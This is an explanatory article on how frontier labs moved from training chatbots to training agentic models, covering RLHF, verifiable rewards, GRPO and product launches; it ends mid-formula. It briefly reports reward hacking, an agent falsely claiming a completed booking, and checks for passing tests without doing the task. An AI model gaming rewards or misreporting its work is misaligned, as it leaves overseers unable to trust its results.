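# From chatbots to agents: the claimed paradigm change in frontier AI development

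## How were chatbots built, and what is an agentic model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots the best-known use of these networks. A person types a message to a chatbot, and the model replies. By 2026 the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also selling agents. An agent also starts from a request, but it delivers a finished piece of work, such as a repaired program, and may open files, run commands and search the web hundreds of times along the way. Agents and chatbots use the same family of networks, but the companies say they have changed how they train these networks and how large they build them.

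### The chatbot recipe, 2022 to 2024

Building a chatbot began with pretraining, in which a network processed hundreds of billions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and in later models trillions, from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the network assigned a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusted its weights, or parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody had to label the text, because the next token served as the correct answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, describe the result as compression, in which the weights come to hold rough approximations of grammar, facts and common sense without explicit rules or database entries.

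A network at this stage is a base model. It continues text, which doesn't always produce an answer. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Laboratories correct this with post-training, which is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves.

The version of post-training that became standard comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how researchers there turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained the network to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt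 and an answer and returns a single number, and the difference between the numbers for two answers predicts which one a person would prefer.

Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model wrote answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the weights towards answers with high scores. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in some pretraining text, the quantity to maximise was

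$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the answer's probability under π, the model being trained, with its probability under the model that had only imitated examples. The penalty grows as the two models diverge, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, training would tend to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

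Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A modest amount of post-training did more to please readers than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI used much the same method on dialogues to train ChatGPT.

But the reward in RLHF is only an estimate of people's opinions. Contractors in the project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments were not in their training data. Each training episode was also very short. Ouyang and colleagues describe the setting as a "bandit environment", in which the model sees one prompt, gives one response and receives its reward. The episode then ends, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of what it wrote.

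### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining comes with its own gauge. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Certainty about the right token means a loss of 0, while a probability of one half means a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, from the company that hosts most openly published models, gives it for a text of t tokens as

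$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Frontier models are now roughly at this level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to set shared safety standards. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (in natural logarithms), which is a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

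Comparisons between laboratories need care because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 900, on one passage. If the first laboratory splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's average loss is 0.9 and its perplexity is about 2.5. If the second splits it into 1,300 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2.0, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure than they should.

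Perplexity also measures only the base model, so it doesn't directly show how well a laboratory has trained a model to act. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He also considers the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

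### Rewards that a program can check

Some questions have a right answer, so training on them doesn't require estimating what a person would like. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. It keeps the RLHF objective above but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which compares the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem and runs the code against tests for a programming problem.

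Reinforcement learning of this kind produced the reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, the chat model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and also with the time the finished model spent reasoning about each problem. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some ordinary writing tasks.

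OpenAI gave few details of its method, but a few months later the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, skipped the imitation stage, and trained the model on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and each right one earns a reward of 1, a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights accordingly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

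Over 10,400 steps of this training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to go back over its own steps, though no one had shown it examples of doing so. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

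However, the resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly at general writing. For the released version, DeepSeek brought back training on examples to imitate and, for the last 400 steps of the final stage, preference-based rewards. DeepSeek thus kept most of the chatbot training process and added a stage to it.

The first reasoning models still gave one response to one prompt, and however long the chain of reasoning, they received no new information while they worked. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent research, accordingly treats o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the point where planning moved into the model itself, with tool use following in later models such as OpenAI's o3.

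### From an answer to a finished job

Suppose someone has a small program that adds up a shop's sales, and it crashes. They paste the program and the error message into a chatbot and ask why it fails. The chatbot replies that the sales file probably contains a blank line, and suggests a correction. The user has to make the change and run the program themselves, then come back if the guess was wrong.

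Now suppose they ask an agent to fix it, in a folder that also holds five tests. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It lists the files in the folder.
2. It opens the program.
3. It runs the tests, and two of the five fail.
4. It opens the sales file, which does contain a blank line.
5. It edits the program to skip blank lines.
6. It runs the tests again, and one still fails.
7. It edits a second line of the program, which cannot handle a price with a comma in it.
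8. It runs the tests a third time, and all five pass.

Then it writes a short message explaining what it changed. This example is invented but typical. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence in OpenAI's coding agent, which reads, tests, edits and tests again.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, including text that requests an action. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. The harness sends the model a prompt with the instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the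 result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool request.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the folder with its program, data and tests. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines it as an object that receives an action, changes its state and returns an observation. In training, the environment comes with a task and a way of scoring the result. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one complete attempt, including every action, every observation and any reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record, which it calls the transcript, from the outcome, because an agent's final report can differ from what it did. For example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database holds a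 reservation.

The following figures for the sales program are illustrative and based on assumed token counts. The chat uses 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens. The agent starts with a 3,000-token prompt, and each action and its result together add 1,500 tokens to it.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to the model | 1 | 9 |
| Actions through tools | 0 | 8 |
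| Tokens in the finished record, roughly | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Input tokens summed over all calls | 600 | 81,000 |

The last row is so large because every call resends the whole record, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains, however, that OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by storing and reusing the work on the unchanged part of the prompt. Real jobs can run far longer than this one. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports that its model MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote a complete compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in 672 tool calls over 4.3 hours.

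Many developers put harnesses around chatbots. In the early systems that Sang and colleagues call pipelines, hand-written scripts or prompts dictated when the model should plan, search or act. Sang and colleagues contrast these with models that learn to make those decisions in training, and they equate the agent's behaviour with the model's. That seems too strong, because a trained model still needs a harness to carry out its requests, and the same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, as Hugging Face notes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "agentic" to the model and harness together. For the laboratories' claim, it is more useful to define an agentic model as one whose own training, and not only the software around it, prepares it to work in such a loop.

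### Parameters and computation

The other part of the claim concerns size, which has two meanings for most current models. In an older, dense network, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the network's blocks with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Total parameters are all the weights in the model, and active parameters are those that any one token uses. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, about 4%. The hardware has to hold all 1.02 trillion because the next token may go to different experts, but the computation for each token is closer to that of a dense model with 42 billion parameters.

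A common rule of thumb turns these figures into the cost of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each training token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Xiaomi pretrained its model on 27 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 42 billion active weights × 27 trillion tokens, or about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Using total weights instead of active weights would make it 24 times too high. The rule ignores some of the computation needed for long texts, and with these inputs it covers only pretraining, not the additional reinforcement learning that makes a model agentic.

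The laboratories say they now train their models to carry out tasks, whereas they used to train them to converse. They also say they build on much larger base models than they did in 2024 and 2025.

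## How have the laboratories described the move from chat to agents?

The leading laboratories have been announcing a move from chat to agents since late 2024. They use the same words to describe how they train their models, what a new product does, or where they expect the market to go. They mention larger base models much less often, and usually as a separate matter.

### The first announcements

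In *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (December 2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company's new models as "built for this new agentic era". He wrote that Google had spent the past year developing "more agentic models", meaning models that understand more of the world around a user, think several steps ahead and act for the user under the user's supervision.

Most of what people could use that day was a chatbot. The one new model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models, and users of the Gemini app got a version optimised for chat. Paid subscribers to the app also got Deep Research, which researches a topic and writes a report. The other agents were prototypes for selected testers: a phone assistant called Project Astra, a coding agent called Jules, and Project Mariner, which works in a web browser. Pichai's colleagues Demis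 Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu reported that Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, but said it was slow and not always accurate. It could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before making a purchase.

Google called Flash's use of tools "native" but didn't explain how it had trained the model to use them. It didn't claim to have built a larger model, either. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu instead emphasized that Flash beat Google's bigger 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed.

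Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang were more cautious that month in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which advises developers based on work with dozens of teams. They separate agents, in which the model chooses its own steps and tools, from workflows, which follow a fixed script like the pipelines described earlier. A workflow might use one call to the model to write an advertisement and the next to translate it. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. They say a single well-prepared call to the model is enough for many applications.

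Schluntz and Zhang attributed the arrival of agents to models that had become better at planning, using tools and recovering from errors. But in their own example, the improvement came from changing the software around the model. They had built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source programs, and spent more time improving its tools than its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with abbreviated file paths after it had moved out of the main folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model.

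Willison praised the article in a blog post, *Building effective agents*, for giving a definition of agents and keeping to it. He complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else shares their chosen definition.

OpenAI gave another definition on 23 January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used its own browser by looking at screenshots of web pages and typing, clicking and scrolling. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes agents as AIs "capable of doing work for you independently". In the launch video, chief executive Sam Altman said, "You give them a task and they go off and do it" (quoted in Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Altman's definition doesn't specify who decides the steps, so a well-built workflow could meet it. Willison also noted that Operator's interface closely resembled Anthropic's demonstration of Claude controlling a computer,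 released the previous October.

According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had trained it to work with the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. That makes it an agentic model in the sense used here. OpenAI had released GPT-4o eight months earlier, so the novelty was in the later training and not in a new, larger base model.

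Operator was a modest product. OpenAI offered it as a "research preview" to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Users had to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and Operator was supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers, and admitted that it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. The company's partners included Instacart, DoorDash and Uber, and it suggested that agents would help businesses turn more visitors into buyers. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) reported that AI companies were racing to "free AI from the chat box", but that every task in OpenAI's demonstrations was already easy to do without an agent.

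### From contest problems to customers' work

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a model that could either answer at once or reason at length first. Anthropic said that in developing it, it had "optimized somewhat less" for mathematics and programming contests and shifted its focus toward tasks closer to what businesses use language models for. This is a more limited statement than declaring a new era, but it is more informative, because developers had used contest problems to showcase the first reasoning models.

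Anthropic released the model alongside Claude Code, which it called its first agentic coding tool. A developer could give Claude Code a job from the command line, and it would search the code, edit files, and write and run tests. Anthropic reported that in early trials it completed some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic released the tool as a limited preview, saying it wanted to learn how developers used Claude for coding so that it could improve future models. The model had the same price per token as the previous one, and Anthropic gave no indication that the base model was larger.

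OpenAI next combined Operator with deep research, a separate agent that searched the web and wrote long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published on 17 July, explains that Operator couldn't write a detailed report, while deep research couldn't click through a site or reach pages behind a login. Many of the requests that users gave Operator were also better suited to deep research. ChatGPT agent put both sets of abilities into one model with a visual browser, a text browser and a command line, all running on a virtual computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its safety documentation, describes this as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", which again suggests further training within an existing line of models.

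OpenAI tested the new model on BrowseComp, its own benchmark for finding obscure information. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. On SpreadsheetBench, it completed 45.5% of the tasks when it could edit the files directly, compared with 71.3% for people. Most paying subscribers could send it 40 messages a month.

OpenAI also kept conversation as part of its agent, saying that ChatGPT agent combined ChatGPT's "conversational fluency" with the strengths of Operator and deep research. Users could start with an ordinary chat, ask for an action, interrupt the work to change the instructions, and carry on from there. OpenAI then shut down the separate Operator site, and it has since labelled the launch post for ChatGPT agent as outdated too.

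### "Agentic" in the Chinese technical reports

In July 2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. Its researchers opened the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), by declaring "a profound paradigm shift towards Agentic Intelligence", which they define as the ability of models to perceive, plan, reason and act autonomously in complex and changing environments. They describe the shift as a departure from "static imitation learning", in which a model learns only from a fixed collection of text. A model that acts can also learn from the results of its actions.

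The product was less of a break from chat. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* launch page recommends the same model for "general-purpose chat and agentic experiences" and says it answers without long reasoning. Customers could give it tools and a task without writing the kind of workflow that Schluntz and Zhang had described. In one example, the model analysed data on remote workers' salaries through 16 calls to a Python programming tool and produced charts and an interactive web page.

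About two weeks later another Beijing company, Zhipu, released GLM-4.5. The paper *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes language models as turning from stores of general knowledge into "general problem-solvers". It lists three abilities that a general model needs: coding, reasoning, and "agentic" ability, which means interacting with external tools and the real world.

Zhipu relied heavily on imitation to train GLM-4.5 as an agent, which counts against the idea that agents mark a departure from imitation. Its researchers had existing models attempt invented tasks with tools, filtered the resulting records, and trained GLM-4.5 to imitate them before using reinforcement learning. They had also included large numbers of synthetic agent records in a middle stage of training, before post-training. Zhipu continued to train for conversation too. It trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks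 and general chat, then used their output to train a single model that could do all three.

Judging by Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, the turn to agents also did not yet imply a particular model size in mid-2025. *GLM-4.5* lists 1,043 billion total parameters for Kimi K2 and 355 billion for GLM-4.5, though each uses 32 billion for any one token. Zhipu presented the smaller total as an advantage, advertising that GLM-4.5 had half the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and a third of Kimi K2's but ranked second, behind OpenAI's o3, on the agentic benchmarks Zhipu selected.

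In August, DeepSeek announced V3.1 as "our first step toward the agent era!" The company attributed the model's better tool use and gains on multi-step tasks to post-training. It also made its service accept requests in Anthropic's format, so developers could try the model in software they had written for Claude. The same model could answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek's chat site had a button for switching between the two.

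### What the builders found hard

On 10 January 2026 several of these companies' leaders spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing organised by Zhipu and Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates an abridged transcript. The transcript is more useful than most launch pages because the speakers talked about what had gone wrong.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, recalled that the company had been pleased with GLM-4.5's coding until users asked the model to make a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. The program needed an interface, rules and scoring that worked together, and the model's version was full of bugs. Tang said that "real environments are often very complex", and that doing well on simpler programming tasks had not prepared the model for them. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments and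 training the model in them with reinforcement learning, along with some examples to imitate.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described the same change in coding. A year or two earlier, his team had mostly given models contest problems, but now it wanted models that could maintain a software project. Even the simplest part of this, opening a folder and reading the file names to decide where to look, takes several turns of interaction with an environment. Lin wanted to move on to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and eventually to ones that could pour a cup of tea.

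Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who had worked at OpenAI and appears in the credits for Operator, drew the most direct link between agents and the size of the base model. Comparing companies that train models with companies that build on them, he said, according to ChinaTalk's transcript, that "larger pre-training is still a key factor" for models that businesses use to get work done, and that companies that only make products find it very hard to do. He added that a strong model still needs a lot of work on the applications and environments around it.

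Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, described the move in engineering terms. According to the summary of his talk, he wanted models to learn more from each training token and to handle longer inputs, and he thought both would produce stronger agents. He said modern networks have their clearest advantage over older designs on long inputs, which agents need to handle. Kimi K2 could by then make 200 to 300 tool calls on one task. To reach that point, Moonshot first had to keep the training of its trillion-parameter network stable, so it developed a technique called QK-Clip.

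Tang worried about the cost of further training. He said that expanding the training data from 10 to 30 terabytes, or even to 100, would probably still bring gains, but that a company might spend one or two billion (he did not specify the currency) and get very little in return. Further intensive reinforcement learning also still brought gains, though smaller ones than before, and a laboratory that retrains its base model has to repeat the reinforcement learning.

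Lin objected to the talk of breakthroughs. He said progress looks linear to the people who build the models, and that even ChatGPT felt that way to them. Small improvements in coding can matter a lot to users, who then experience the change as sudden.

Zhipu soon announced another era. In *GLM-5*, published in February 2026, its researchers say that their new model marks the transition from "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and largely accept what the model writes, to "agentic engineering". They tested it on an internal set of tasks that covered building websites, writing the software behind them, and carrying out longer projects. The contrast was now between two ways of using a coding model, rather than between chat and agents.

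### Xiaomi names both changes

In March 2026 Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro, the predecessor of the MiMo-V2.5-Pro model whose training costs were estimated above. In a section of the launch page headed "Scaling the Foundation", Xiaomi says it increased both the model's size and the computation used to train it. The model has more than 1 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, about three times as many as its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Flash. In a section shortly after that, headed "From chat to agent", Xiaomi describes extending post-training to a broader range of agent tasks, so that the model would do more than answer questions or generate "polished demos".

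According to Xiaomi's page for developers, the company first built the larger base, then used additional computation to train it in agent scenarios. That training combined imitation with reinforcement learning and took place in many harnesses. Xiaomi particularly wanted the model to work well in OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness for general-purpose agents. It called the result a leap "from Coding to Claw", meaning from writing programs to doing all sorts of jobs on a computer.

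The page does not explain what made either step difficult, or how much each contributed. Xiaomi's score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rose from 41 for Flash to 49 for Pro, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Xiaomi changed the base model and the agent training together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the eight-point gain came from each. The model's size was also new mainly for Xiaomi. Moonshot had released a model with a similar total number of parameters eight months earlier, though Xiaomi's uses about 30% more parameters for each token.

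Xiaomi tested demand before the launch by putting an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, under the name Hunter Alpha. The company reports that the model processed more than a trillion tokens there and that its heaviest users were all coding tools. This is some evidence that developers wanted a model for agents, though coding was the one area where agents were already widely used. The claim of a leap to general work rests on benchmarks, and their results are mixed. MiMo-V2-Pro scored slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one OpenClaw benchmark, PinchBench (81.0 to 79.2), and below it on another, ClawEval (61.5 to 66.3).

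Xiaomi claimed that its model, MiMo-V2-Pro, was better than Sonnet 4.6 in overall hands-on use. VentureBeat gives a less favorable comparison from GDPval-AA, which tests agents on professional tasks and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Sonnet 4.6 had 1633 points and MiMo-V2-Pro had 1426, which was still the highest rating for any Chinese model at the time. Under the standard Elo formula, a 207-point gap means the lower-rated model would win about 23% of direct comparisons.

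Price was a large part of the offer. Xiaomi advertised its model at one-fifth of the price of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but the actual saving depends on how much an agent reads and writes. At the listed prices, a long job that sends the model 10 million tokens in total and gets 200,000 back would cost $10.60 with Xiaomi, $33 with Sonnet and $55 with Opus, assuming no discount for repeated text and that each prompt is below 256,000 tokens. The claim is about right for Opus, but Xiaomi's price is closer to a third of Sonnet's, because agents read far more than they write and the price difference is smaller for input than for output.

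Luo Fuli, who heads Xiaomi's team and earlier worked on DeepSeek-R1, called the release a "quiet ambush" in a post on X. VentureBeat reports her as saying that the team had settled the model's structure months in advance, and that this gave it an advantage when the industry turned to agents unexpectedly fast. The structure includes a form of attention that reduces the computing resources needed for very long inputs, up to a million tokens, and a component that predicts several tokens at once to make the model faster. Both suit an agent, whose record grows with every step. If the speed of the change was unexpected, though, the team can't have planned for it precisely, and its choices may have been partly lucky.

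### Agents that keep running

The agents of 2025 acted only on request, but in September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can also act on their own initiative. Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI added them to its $20 plan; they had previously been available only on more expensive subscriptions.

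Tibo Sottiaux, who runs both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex at OpenAI, explained the idea on Lenny's Podcast in October. According to a summary of the interview, nextbigwhat's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026), he thinks the loops people now set up by hand for their agents are a passing phase. Dots are meant to run continuously, learn from feedback and work out what a user wants without explicit configuration. He also predicted that agents will perform most actions on the internet.

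Agents could account for most of the clicks, as predicted, even if people still did most of their errands themselves. An agent may open dozens of pages to compare flights, when a person would have chosen one after looking at three. Sottiaux was also promoting a product that would benefit if businesses redesigned their websites for agents, as the summary recommends.

Meta made a similar bet with Muse, its personal agent. Nextbigwhat describes Muse Wonder, Meta's new frontier model, as a model for personal and professional agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Setting up an account takes much less trust than letting an agent spend money, so the figure is better evidence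 of curiosity than of use.

### Comparing the claims

| Date | Company and release | What the agent is supposed to do | Stated change in training | On offer at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 | Act for a user who supervises | None described | A chat model and tool access; prototypes for testers |
| December 2024 | Anthropic, advice to developers | Choose its own steps and tools | None described | Access to Claude for developers |
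| January 2025 | OpenAI, Operator | Take a task and work independently | Reinforcement learning on screen interfaces | A preview for $200 a month |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Code | Edit and test code with a developer involved | Less emphasis on contests, more on business tasks | A limited preview |
| July 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Perceive, plan, reason and act | A departure from static imitation | Downloadable weights |
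| July 2025 | Zhipu, GLM-4.5 | Use tools and interact with the world | Imitation of agent records, then reinforcement learning | Downloadable weights and paid access |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek, V3.1 | Use tools over several steps | More post-training for tool use | A chat site and developer access |
| March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | Complete jobs "without human intervention" | A larger base, then broader agent training | Paid access at a low price |
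| September 2026 | OpenAI, Dots | Run continuously and learn a user's goals | None described | Personal agents for subscribers |

Over these two years, the companies came to promise much more independent agents. Pichai described agents that would act under supervision, and OpenAI's Operator handed control back to the user whenever it needed a password. Xiaomi later promised that its model could plan long tasks and deliver the results without human intervention, and OpenAI's Dots can start work without being asked. These descriptions come from companies selling the products, which may be less independent than promised.

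The companies' statements about training deserve more weight than their announcements of a new era, because they make specific claims. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to operate a screen. Anthropic said it had moved effort from one kind of task to another, and Zhipu published much of its procedure. All three describe real changes in how they made their models, but whether such changes amount to a new paradigm is a separate question. A company that charges by the token has a reason to say they do, since one job for an agent can use far more tokens than a conversation.

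There is much less evidence for larger base models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave no parameter counts in these launches. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* plots models' coding scores against their size, with the proprietary models placed to one side and marked "unknown".

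## How are models trained to act, and why is that harder than training a chatbot?

Laboratories train agents with reinforcement learning, which they also used to train ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Agents are harder to train mostly because they may take dozens of steps before a test shows whether they have succeeded, whereas a chatbot in training writes one answer.

### One step or many

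Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the difference mathematically. Chatbot training tries to maximise

$$J_{\text{chat}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(a) \,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ for the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model draws one answer, a, receives the reward r(a), and the episode ends. E means the average over all the answers the model might give. Zhang and colleagues use this formula whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a program that checks the answer, so even DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning about a mathematics problem counts as one step.

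For an agent, the quantity is

$$J_{\text{agent}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) \,\big]$$

Now the model draws a whole rollout, τ, of T steps, numbered from 0. At step t the environment is in state s_t, the model takes an action a_t (writing text or using a tool), and R gives the reward for that action in that state. Most steps have a reward of zero. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at the hundredth step counts as 0.37.

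Each action can change the next state, and the model only ever receives part of the state, called an observation (o_t). When the agent repaired the shop's sales program, the blank line was in the sales file from the start, but it didn't appear in the agent's observations until the agent opened the file. A task with this structure is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

Conversations also have many turns, and a chatbot that asks a good question now may give a better answer later. But *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLHF often scores each reply separately. Laboratories chose to train chatbots with the one-step formula, but conversation doesn't require it.

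### The training loop

*Let It Flow* (2025), from a joint team at Alibaba, describes in unusual detail the systems used to train an agent. The team built the Agentic Learning Ecosystem, a set of three programs, and used it to train an open coding agent called ROME. ROME has about 30 billion total parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so it is more useful for understanding how the process works than for estimating what it costs OpenAI or Anthropic.

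The loop depends on a supply of environments. Each of Alibaba's environments contains a task description, the source files, instructions for recreating the same software setup on any machine, and a set of tests. The tests are the verifier, the program that checks whether an agent has succeeded. Other AI agents did much of the building. One drafted tasks from bug reports and fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and another turned the drafts into working environments. A third ran a known solution to confirm that each task was possible, then looked for ways to pass the tests without completing the task.

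To generate a rollout, a program called ROCK starts a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can't damage anything else. The harness, iFlow CLI, assembles the prompts and runs the tools, while the training program, ROLL, supplies the model's output. When the attempt ends, the verifier scores it, and ROME gets a positive reward only if every test passed. ROLL then adjusts the weights, copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop repeats.

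Before reinforcement learning, the team continued ROME's pretraining on about 500 billion tokens, mostly of software tasks, and then on about 300 billion tokens of rollouts from stronger models, including Claude. They then trained it to imitate roughly a million examples, 70% of them agent tasks. The reinforcement learning used only about 2,000 tasks. It had to come last because it works by rewarding successes, and a model with no practice at using a command line will rarely succeed.

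### Learning from a group of attempts

Many laboratories adjust the weights with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. In symbols, the score that it gives each attempt in a group, called the advantage, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In this formula, r_i is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the six failures. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If only 1 of the 8 attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

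Too large a change could ruin the model, so GRPO sets a limit. For each token it maximises

$$\min\left( w\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A} \right)$$

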